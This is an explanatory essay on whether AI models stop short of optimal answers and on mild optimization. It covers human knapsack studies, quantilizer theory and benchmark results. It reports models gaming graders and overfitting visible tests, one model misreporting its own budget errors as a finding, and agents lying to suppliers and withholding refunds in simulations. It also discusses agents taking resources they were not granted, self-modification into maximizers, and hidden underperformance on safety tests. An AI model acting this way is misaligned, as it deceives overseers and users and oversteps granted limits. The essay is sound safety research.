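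### How people pack a knapsack

People also stop before they find the best answer, but not in the way a fixed aspiration level predicts. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016), 20 volunteers attempted eight knapsack problems twice each. They clicked on items to add or remove them, and the screen always showed the total weight and value. They had four minutes per attempt and earned up to $4, depending on how close they came to the best value.

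People found the best selection in 37.4% of attempts, and their selections averaged 97.4% of the best possible value. Filling the knapsack at random would have reached 85.3%. Like the models in ConstraintBench, people found it much easier to come close to the optimum than to reach it. The screen added up the totals for them, so addition errors can't explain why they fell short.

On average, participants submitted their answer after 172 of the 240 seconds, and they rarely ran out of time. They still searched for longer than was useful, because the average gain from further changes soon dropped to zero and they spent most of their time after that point.

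Murawski and Bossaerts take this as evidence against both rules. A searcher who weighs gains against effort would have stopped when the gains ended. A satisficer would have kept improving its solution until it reached its aspiration level, then stopped at once. If participants had set their aspiration levels too high to reach, they would have continued until time ran out, which they almost never did.

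The argument works against a fixed aspiration level, but less well against Simon's full account. A participant who starts with a high aspiration might search without success, gradually lower it and then submit the best selection found so far. This would produce a long search without gains that still ends before the deadline. The experiment did not measure aspirations, so this explanation is untested. Participants may also have kept searching because they couldn't tell whether they had found the optimum. Among those who found it on their first attempt, 31.2% missed it on the second.

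The experiment also suggests why a fresh start can help. Participants usually began with the items that offered the most value per unit of weight, then swapped items. They mostly removed items they had added recently and rarely reconsidered the early ones, so their first full knapsack strongly influenced their final selection. Each participant considered only 3.6% of the possible selections on average, but the 20 participants together covered 42.1%, and on every problem at least one of them found the best selection quickly.

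A fresh agent might help for the same reason, by dropping an early assumption that its predecessor no longer questioned. The parallel is loose, because Murawski and Bossaerts partly blame the limits of human memory, while a language model can reread its whole record. The participants also continued well after their gains had ended, whereas many agents on long engineering tasks stop after delivering a piece of work, whether or not they are still improving.

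### First attempts in real work

Most office work has no score, unlike the poem and knapsack tasks, so a worker has to judge when a draft is good enough. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met this standard. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

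That preference matters for any explanation based on a threshold, because a model that overrates its draft could stop too early even with the same aspiration level as a careful employee. Suppose both stop when they judge the quality to be 80, but the model rates its own work 20 points too high. The model will then submit work worth 60. Raising its standards would help, but so would assessing the draft more accurately.

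*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, rather than raising the limit and trying again.

GPT-6 Astra may have judged the experiment good enough, or it may have missed a problem. If it missed a problem, it made an error of diagnosis, which a higher aspiration level would not necessarily have prevented. A satisficer would rely on a first attempt, but workers who can't see what is wrong with their draft often do too.

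### Could training create a threshold?

If models do have something like an aspiration level, training is a plausible source, although this is conjecture. Developers often train models on tasks with a clear pass mark, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. Suppose that in the earlier example, a score of 60 or more earns a reward of 1, a lower score earns nothing, and each attempt subtracts 0.02.

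At a score of 45, the model should try again because another attempt has a 40% chance of passing. At 62, it should stop because another attempt lowers the reward by 0.02 and can't add anything. If the reward were instead the score divided by 100, another attempt at 62 would add 0.072 on average, more than the 0.02 penalty, and the model should continue until it reaches 80. Training with a pass mark therefore produces exactly the behavior of a satisficer with a threshold of 60, even though the training process maximizes reward throughout.

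Each further attempt could lower the expected reward if long answers are penalized or if a limit cuts off runs before they finish. The risk of damaging a working solution would have a similar effect. If each further change has a 2% chance of breaking a program that already passes, and the model can't go back to the earlier version, another change lowers the expected reward by about 0.02. Making the program faster would not offset this loss, because the reward depends only on correctness.

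Training on human preferences could have the same effect. Raters see a complete and plausible answer, but usually not the better one the model might have found with another hour of work. If they reward answers for looking finished, the model may learn to make them look finished. A model trained in these ways might carry this habit into open-ended tasks that have no pass mark.

Two findings count against a simple version of this account. When agents repair software that is checked by hidden tests, they often keep working long after their first correct version, although this may only be because they can't tell that they have passed. Current models also differ widely in how much of a long time limit they use, which would be surprising if every developer's pass-or-fail training produced the same threshold for a good enough result.

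The closest training evidence comes from Astorga and colleagues' small knapsack models, which found the optimum more often when training credited each move instead of only the finished knapsack. So the form of the reward can affect the quality of valid answers. But the two methods also differed in when the model received credit and how they compared alternative moves, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of pass marks.

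Any threshold that training creates must also be flexible. GPT-5.5 tripled its score after reading a short message about what was achievable, with no further training. Claude Opus 5.5 designed better aircraft when it had a longer time limit, even though it mostly didn't use up that time. If these models have learned to aim for "good enough", they seem to infer what that means from cues in the task, including the size of the budget and any hint about how well others could do.

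## Is it safer for models not to maximize?

A model that settles for a good enough solution to a knapsack problem loses value without making anyone safer. Some AI safety researchers still want very capable systems to settle for good enough, because the objective a person writes down seldom covers everything they care about. These researchers have a specific kind of restraint in mind, which can be compared with what current models do.

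### Objectives that leave something out

Suppose a delivery firm tells an agent to maximize the number of parcels delivered per day. Shorter routes raise the number, and so does cutting the drivers' breaks. The objective doesn't include breaks, so the plan that delivers the most parcels will have none. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general problem. He argues that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values.

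*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a simple program that learned a boat-racing game by maximizing its score. It never finished the race, because circling past the same boost earned more points. The score was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Most actions that raise a proxy also serve the goal, but an action can score highest by exploiting what the proxy leaves out.

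Taylor and colleagues use the term *mild optimization* for pursuing a goal without trying too hard, and stopping once it has been achieved pretty well. Capping the goal isn't enough to produce this behavior, because an agent told to make only 1,000 paperclips might still use every resource it can find to make certain it has made them and that its sensors work.

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" also notes that many AI systems of 2016 were mild only because they lacked resources and ability. The same applies to a model that answers {A, B} because it can't find the better selection, {B, C}. Its successor will find {B, C}, and any safety that came from the failure will be gone.

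### Sampling from the top instead of taking the best

The best-known formal proposal is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected value on the stated objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random according to the original weights. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only from actions the person might have taken.

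The guarantee follows from one inequality. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cutoff get probability zero. The actions above it had a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets a little less.) Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is the harm from action a and is never negative, multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

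Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose the trusted actions' scores on the stated objective are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one in 10,000 of these actions causes a disaster worth −10,000 points, which the objective does not include. In the worst case, the actions that cause disasters are the highest-scoring ones.

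| Agent | Average score on the objective | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 50 | 0.01% | 1 | 49 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95 | 0.1% | 10 | 85 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 99.5 | 1% | 100 | −0.5 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 100% | 10,000 | −9,900 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 gains 4.5 points on the objective but risks another 90 points of harm. The net result, 100 − 50q − 1/q, peaks at about 86 when q ≈ 0.14. A designer who knew the disasters were less common or less severe would choose a smaller q.

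MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, reports that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm. In the argument, an adversary decides where the hidden harm lies. If a strategy picks some action far more often than the trusted distribution does, the adversary can put all the harm on that action. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the objective and closeness to human behavior is vulnerable to this because it usually still settles on a single action.

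### What the guarantee leaves out

A 0.01-quantilizer can make a catastrophe up to 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so this limit is reassuring only if that distribution is very safe. If one in 1,000 ordinary human actions led to a catastrophe, up to 10% of the quantilizer's actions could.

The guarantee also covers single choices better than long sequences. Suppose an agent applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to each of six steps, and only one exact sequence of steps is harmful. The agent can choose each step at most 10 times as often as the person would, so it could carry out the harmful sequence up to a million (10⁶) times as often. Choosing among whole six-step plans would keep the factor at 10, but it requires a trusted distribution over those plans. MIRI lists poor behavior in repeated games among the known weaknesses of ordinary quantilizers.

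Carey identifies a less obvious gap in the proof, which assumes that whatever the objective omits can do unlimited harm but only limited good. If people's ordinary actions also bring large benefits that the objective omits, those benefits can offset the harms and make the trusted distribution look safe on average. The top 1% might then contain the harms without the benefits. When the omitted harms and benefits are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

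Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed objectives. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the stated objective rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize it leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat the maximizing agent on the true goal in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of these, a pinball game, was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule the theorem describes.

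Taylor and colleagues think the main difficulty is defining a distribution whose top 1% is likely to solve the task, while a random draw from the whole distribution is still safe. A contributor to the newsletter of the research organization Forethought also thinks that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Can a satisficer turn into a maximizer?

Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that Simon's satisficer, which stops at an acceptable result, isn't stable, even though it looks like a simpler way to get the same restraint. Armstrong's satisficer can stop once its expected utility reaches a target. With a target of nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten.

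A maximizer's expected result on any goal is at least as good as a satisficer's, because the satisficer will sometimes pass up the better decision. A satisficer that can rewrite its own program can therefore take an easy route to its target by becoming a maximizer, which then works out the remaining steps.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. A game show contestant has a target of nine paperclips, and her prize depends on a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss her expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she turns herself into a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for ten, and her expected prize is (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets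 it.

Several replies in the discussion weaken the argument without removing the worry:

- An agent that is already on course to meet its target gains nothing by changing. But nothing in its rule forbids the change either, because the rule doesn't say which of several acceptable actions to take.
- The designer could build the threshold into the goal, so that a tenth paperclip is worth nothing. Rewriting then has no benefit, but the agent is already a maximizer of a capped goal. It may keep counting its nine paperclips forever to become slightly more certain of them.
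- The contestant could choose a whole strategy in advance and decide to refuse the nine. She would then need no rewriting, though only because she would already behave as a maximizer does.

An agent that can't modify itself could also build a maximizing helper, which might keep running after the agent had met its own goal. Models already routinely do a harmless version of this when they write code that gives a scheduling problem to a maximizing solver.

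MIRI argues that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If one in a million human plans involves launching an unrestricted maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan in any decision, however well the plan scores. This protection depends on how rare dangerous plans are in the trusted distribution. People who write software often launch optimizers, so a distribution based on their work would have to distinguish a scheduling solver from something more dangerous.

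### When more optimization hurts

If the danger is extreme pursuit of a proxy, further work should at some point raise the proxy and lower the real result. OWE-Bench can be used to look for that point because Cole and colleagues scored each finished solution on both the cases provided with the task and hidden ones. Across 21 tasks, solutions scored 18 points higher on the provided cases.

This gap was 10.6 points where both sets of cases were drawn in the same way and 23.8 where they differed by design, for example because the hidden cases came from other machines or regions. Much of the gap therefore reflects a harder test rather than excessive optimization.

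Choosing attempts by their scores on the provided cases usually still helped. When Cole and colleagues picked the best of eight attempts this way, its hidden score was 6.4 points higher than a random attempt's, about half the gain from picking by hidden score. The average gain was positive on 20 of the 21 tasks.

Picking the best of eight is a mild form of optimization. An action can be picked only if it is among the eight samples, and the chance of that is at most 8 × D(a), the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/8. Cole and colleagues found attempts to exploit the task or its grader in 1.3% of runs, so even if such attempts always beat the other samples, they would be picked at most about one time in ten.

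The proxy tended to be less useful on tasks where it was more inflated. The rank correlation between the gap and the share of the possible gain that selection recovered was −0.81. Selection recovered 71% of the possible gain in physical engineering but only 34% in software engineering, where one attempt in seven passed every available check and then scored zero on the hidden workloads. On a task about detecting faults in bearings, every solution got a perfect score on the provided data, so the score couldn't rank them.

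Gemini 4 Argon comes closest to the failure that mild optimization is meant to prevent. It scored 35 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. On three tasks that involved reconstructing mechanical parts, the attempt that scored highest on the provided cases did no better on hidden parts than a random attempt. In a database program, the model also added shortcuts that depended on quirks of the practice data.

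More working time didn't generally have this effect. On two tasks that Cole and colleagues followed closely, the hidden score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and by about 2 in the last. On the aircraft task, though, some agents worked past their best design and submitted a worse one. Some finished runs on those two tasks also ended with a lower hidden score after an extra hour. In nearly nine-tenths of these, the score on the provided cases had held steady or risen, so the agent had no warning.

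Agents are also poor judges of when they have reached that point. When Cole and colleagues asked models to forecast their hidden scores, the forecasts were 21 points too high on average. In half of the runs, the model mentioned that its solution might not generalize, but its forecasts were just as inflated. Telling agents to check every change against the provided cases made them resubmit their work unchanged more often (18% of the time, compared with 3%) but did not change the hidden score. Stopping earlier would have reduced real performance in most of these runs, while a more varied set of test cases would have addressed the cause.

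### Is current underuse mild in this sense?

The kind of restraint Taylor and colleagues want would increase with the possible harm, keep side effects small, and last through long or confusing tasks. A useful version would let the model optimize fully when a user wants the best possible answer to a harmless problem.

The earlier sections offer little evidence that the amount of budget models leave unused depends on how much harm a mistake could do. On long engineering tasks, agents tended to stop after submitting something, whatever their score. Claude Opus 5.5 sensibly reserved time for a final check, but the reserve depended on the deadline, not on the possible harm. The studies of early stopping varied time limits, budgets and hints, but not how much damage a wrong move could do. Models may respond to the stakes, but this remains untested.

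A modest result also doesn't mean that a model behaved well. Several models earned little in the vending simulations yet lied to suppliers or withheld refunds. Claude Opus 4.8 is a partial exception because it formed fewer cartels than its predecessors. Limiting harmful methods in this way is much closer to the kind of restraint the safety argument is about than leaving shelf space or cash unused.

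Asking a model to do more also doesn't reliably end underuse. Claude Fable 5.1 often stopped early even when asked to work for a set time, and agents in the poetry experiments mostly stopped using labels when a harness prompted them to keep improving. Yet a short message about achievable scores greatly improved GPT-5.5's result. Users who don't know which wording removes the restraint can't remove it deliberately, and they may do so by accident.

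### Runaway behavior in simple balancing tasks

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests whether a model's disposition not to maximize lasts through a long task. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini attempted four simple tasks based on biology and economics, in which taking as much as possible is the wrong policy. Each model attempted each task 10 times, for 100 steps per attempt, and received a written reward after every step.

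Two of the tasks involved *homeostasis*, which means keeping a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. Random changes pushed the quantity up or down, and the reward fell if it moved too far in either direction. Both models could mostly do this with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often began well, then pushed one far above its target and neglected the other.

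At step 28 of one GPT-4o mini run, the first quantity was within a few units of its target, but the second was already 287 units too high. Starting at step 31, the model added 15 units to the second quantity, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions it kept increasing the amount it added. By step 99, with its context window still far from full, the model was adding 325 units at a time, and the second quantity was almost 11,000 units above its target.

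A third task asked the model to divide up to 10 units per step between two stocks, where each extra unit of a stock added less value than the last. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with nearly even splits but drifted towards the first stock, giving it everything from step 11 onwards. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. If, for illustration, each stock's value were the square root of its size, this would be worth 45.2, compared with 49.6 for an even division of the same total. A hint about the need for balance improved results considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

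In the fourth task, each model harvested food that grew back. One model underused the supply, letting it reach its maximum and then taking too little, while the other overused it, taking so much that regrowth slowed.

These runs are evidence against a stable disposition to optimize mildly, at least in two small models from 2024. They are weaker evidence for Pihlakas and Kuriakose's interpretation that the models are maximizers underneath. In the homeostasis tasks, overshooting the target lowered the reward, so a system that maximized its reward would have stayed at the target. The models instead raised a quantity they had not been asked to raise.

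Another hypothesis from the same paper fits the record better. The models may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions, so that 15, 20, 25 led to 30. This resembles the running-sum experiments, where errors in a model's earlier answers led to more errors. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta leave open whether the failures come from limited ability, training or some default tendency. They publish selected runs to illustrate the failures and give no total scores, so it is unknown how often newer models would fail in the same way. But if a model's behavior can drift from balanced to excessive without any change in its instructions, its earlier moderation is a poor safeguard.

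### Using a budget and seeking a larger one

The arguments for mild optimization are mostly about drastic plans and resources that nobody offered. Taylor and colleagues imagine a team that asks an AI system to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve a plan to rent computing power for a broad search, but object to one that multiplied robotic laboratories and damaged the biosphere. Both plans use resources on a large scale, but only the second has effects the team would never accept.

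Almost any goal gives a capable agent some reason to acquire more money, computing power or influence. Taylor and colleagues treat removing this incentive as a separate research problem. Solving it would make mild optimization easier, because designers could give a system just enough capacity for a good result without worrying that it would acquire more.

Adding item E to {A, B} involves none of this. The bag's limit is fixed, every feasible selection is acceptable, and the objective covers everything the user wants. Carey's essay *When to use quantilization* covers this case. If the trusted actions carry no hidden harm, an agent that stays among them can simply optimize. By the same reasoning, if all the actions score about the same on the objective, the agent should imitate the trusted distribution, because departing from it adds risk and gains nothing.

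The same distinction applies to longer tasks. An agent with an eight-hour limit and one processor can work for all eight hours without taking anything it wasn't given. If it rents a second processor, extends its own deadline or uses a password it happened to find, it is taking something it wasn't given, even if it does so in the first ten minutes and then stops early. But an agent can still cause problems while staying within its limits. One with 100 permitted emails may annoy 100 suppliers, and the delivery firm's planner can abolish breaks without exceeding any budget.

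Developers' published rules similarly restrict what a model may seek, but don't ask it to leave part of a granted budget unused. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rule out accumulating computing power, data or credentials as a goal of the model's own, and ask the model to limit side effects. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out seeking power without authorization, but it also treats needless unhelpfulness as a real downside and tells the model not to secretly withhold effort on assigned work.

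### What unpredictable restraint costs

One argument against relying on underuse for safety is that the user loses value, often without being able to see it. Suppose a relief agency asks for the best way to load a truck and gets a valid plan that leaves room for another crate of medicine. The agency could overrule the model if it reported leaving 20 units free and explained why, but if the model presents the plan as optimal, the agency has no cue to check it.

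Underuse also distorts safety testing. Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, but a test measures only what the model did under one set of conditions. In Cole and colleagues' results, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% over eight attempts per task, but its best attempts averaged 68.3%. If a score of 60% on some hazardous task called for extra safeguards, the average would not trigger them, but the best of eight would, and someone trying to misuse the model can make eight attempts.

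Results also depend on what the agent is told. The message about achievable scores and a longer stated time limit each raised a model's results without new training. Cole and colleagues therefore treat the time limit as part of the test and want each score reported with the time used.

Evaluations can also overestimate ability. If Cole and colleagues had graded the three strongest models on the cases the agents could see, those models would have averaged 64 instead of 48. But overestimating a dangerous ability leads to unneeded safeguards, while underestimating it can lead to a release without necessary ones. A model that hid an ability on purpose could also leave much the same record as one that stopped early out of habit, with a valid answer, a claim that the work was complete and hours left unused. Concealment therefore becomes harder to notice as the habit becomes more common.
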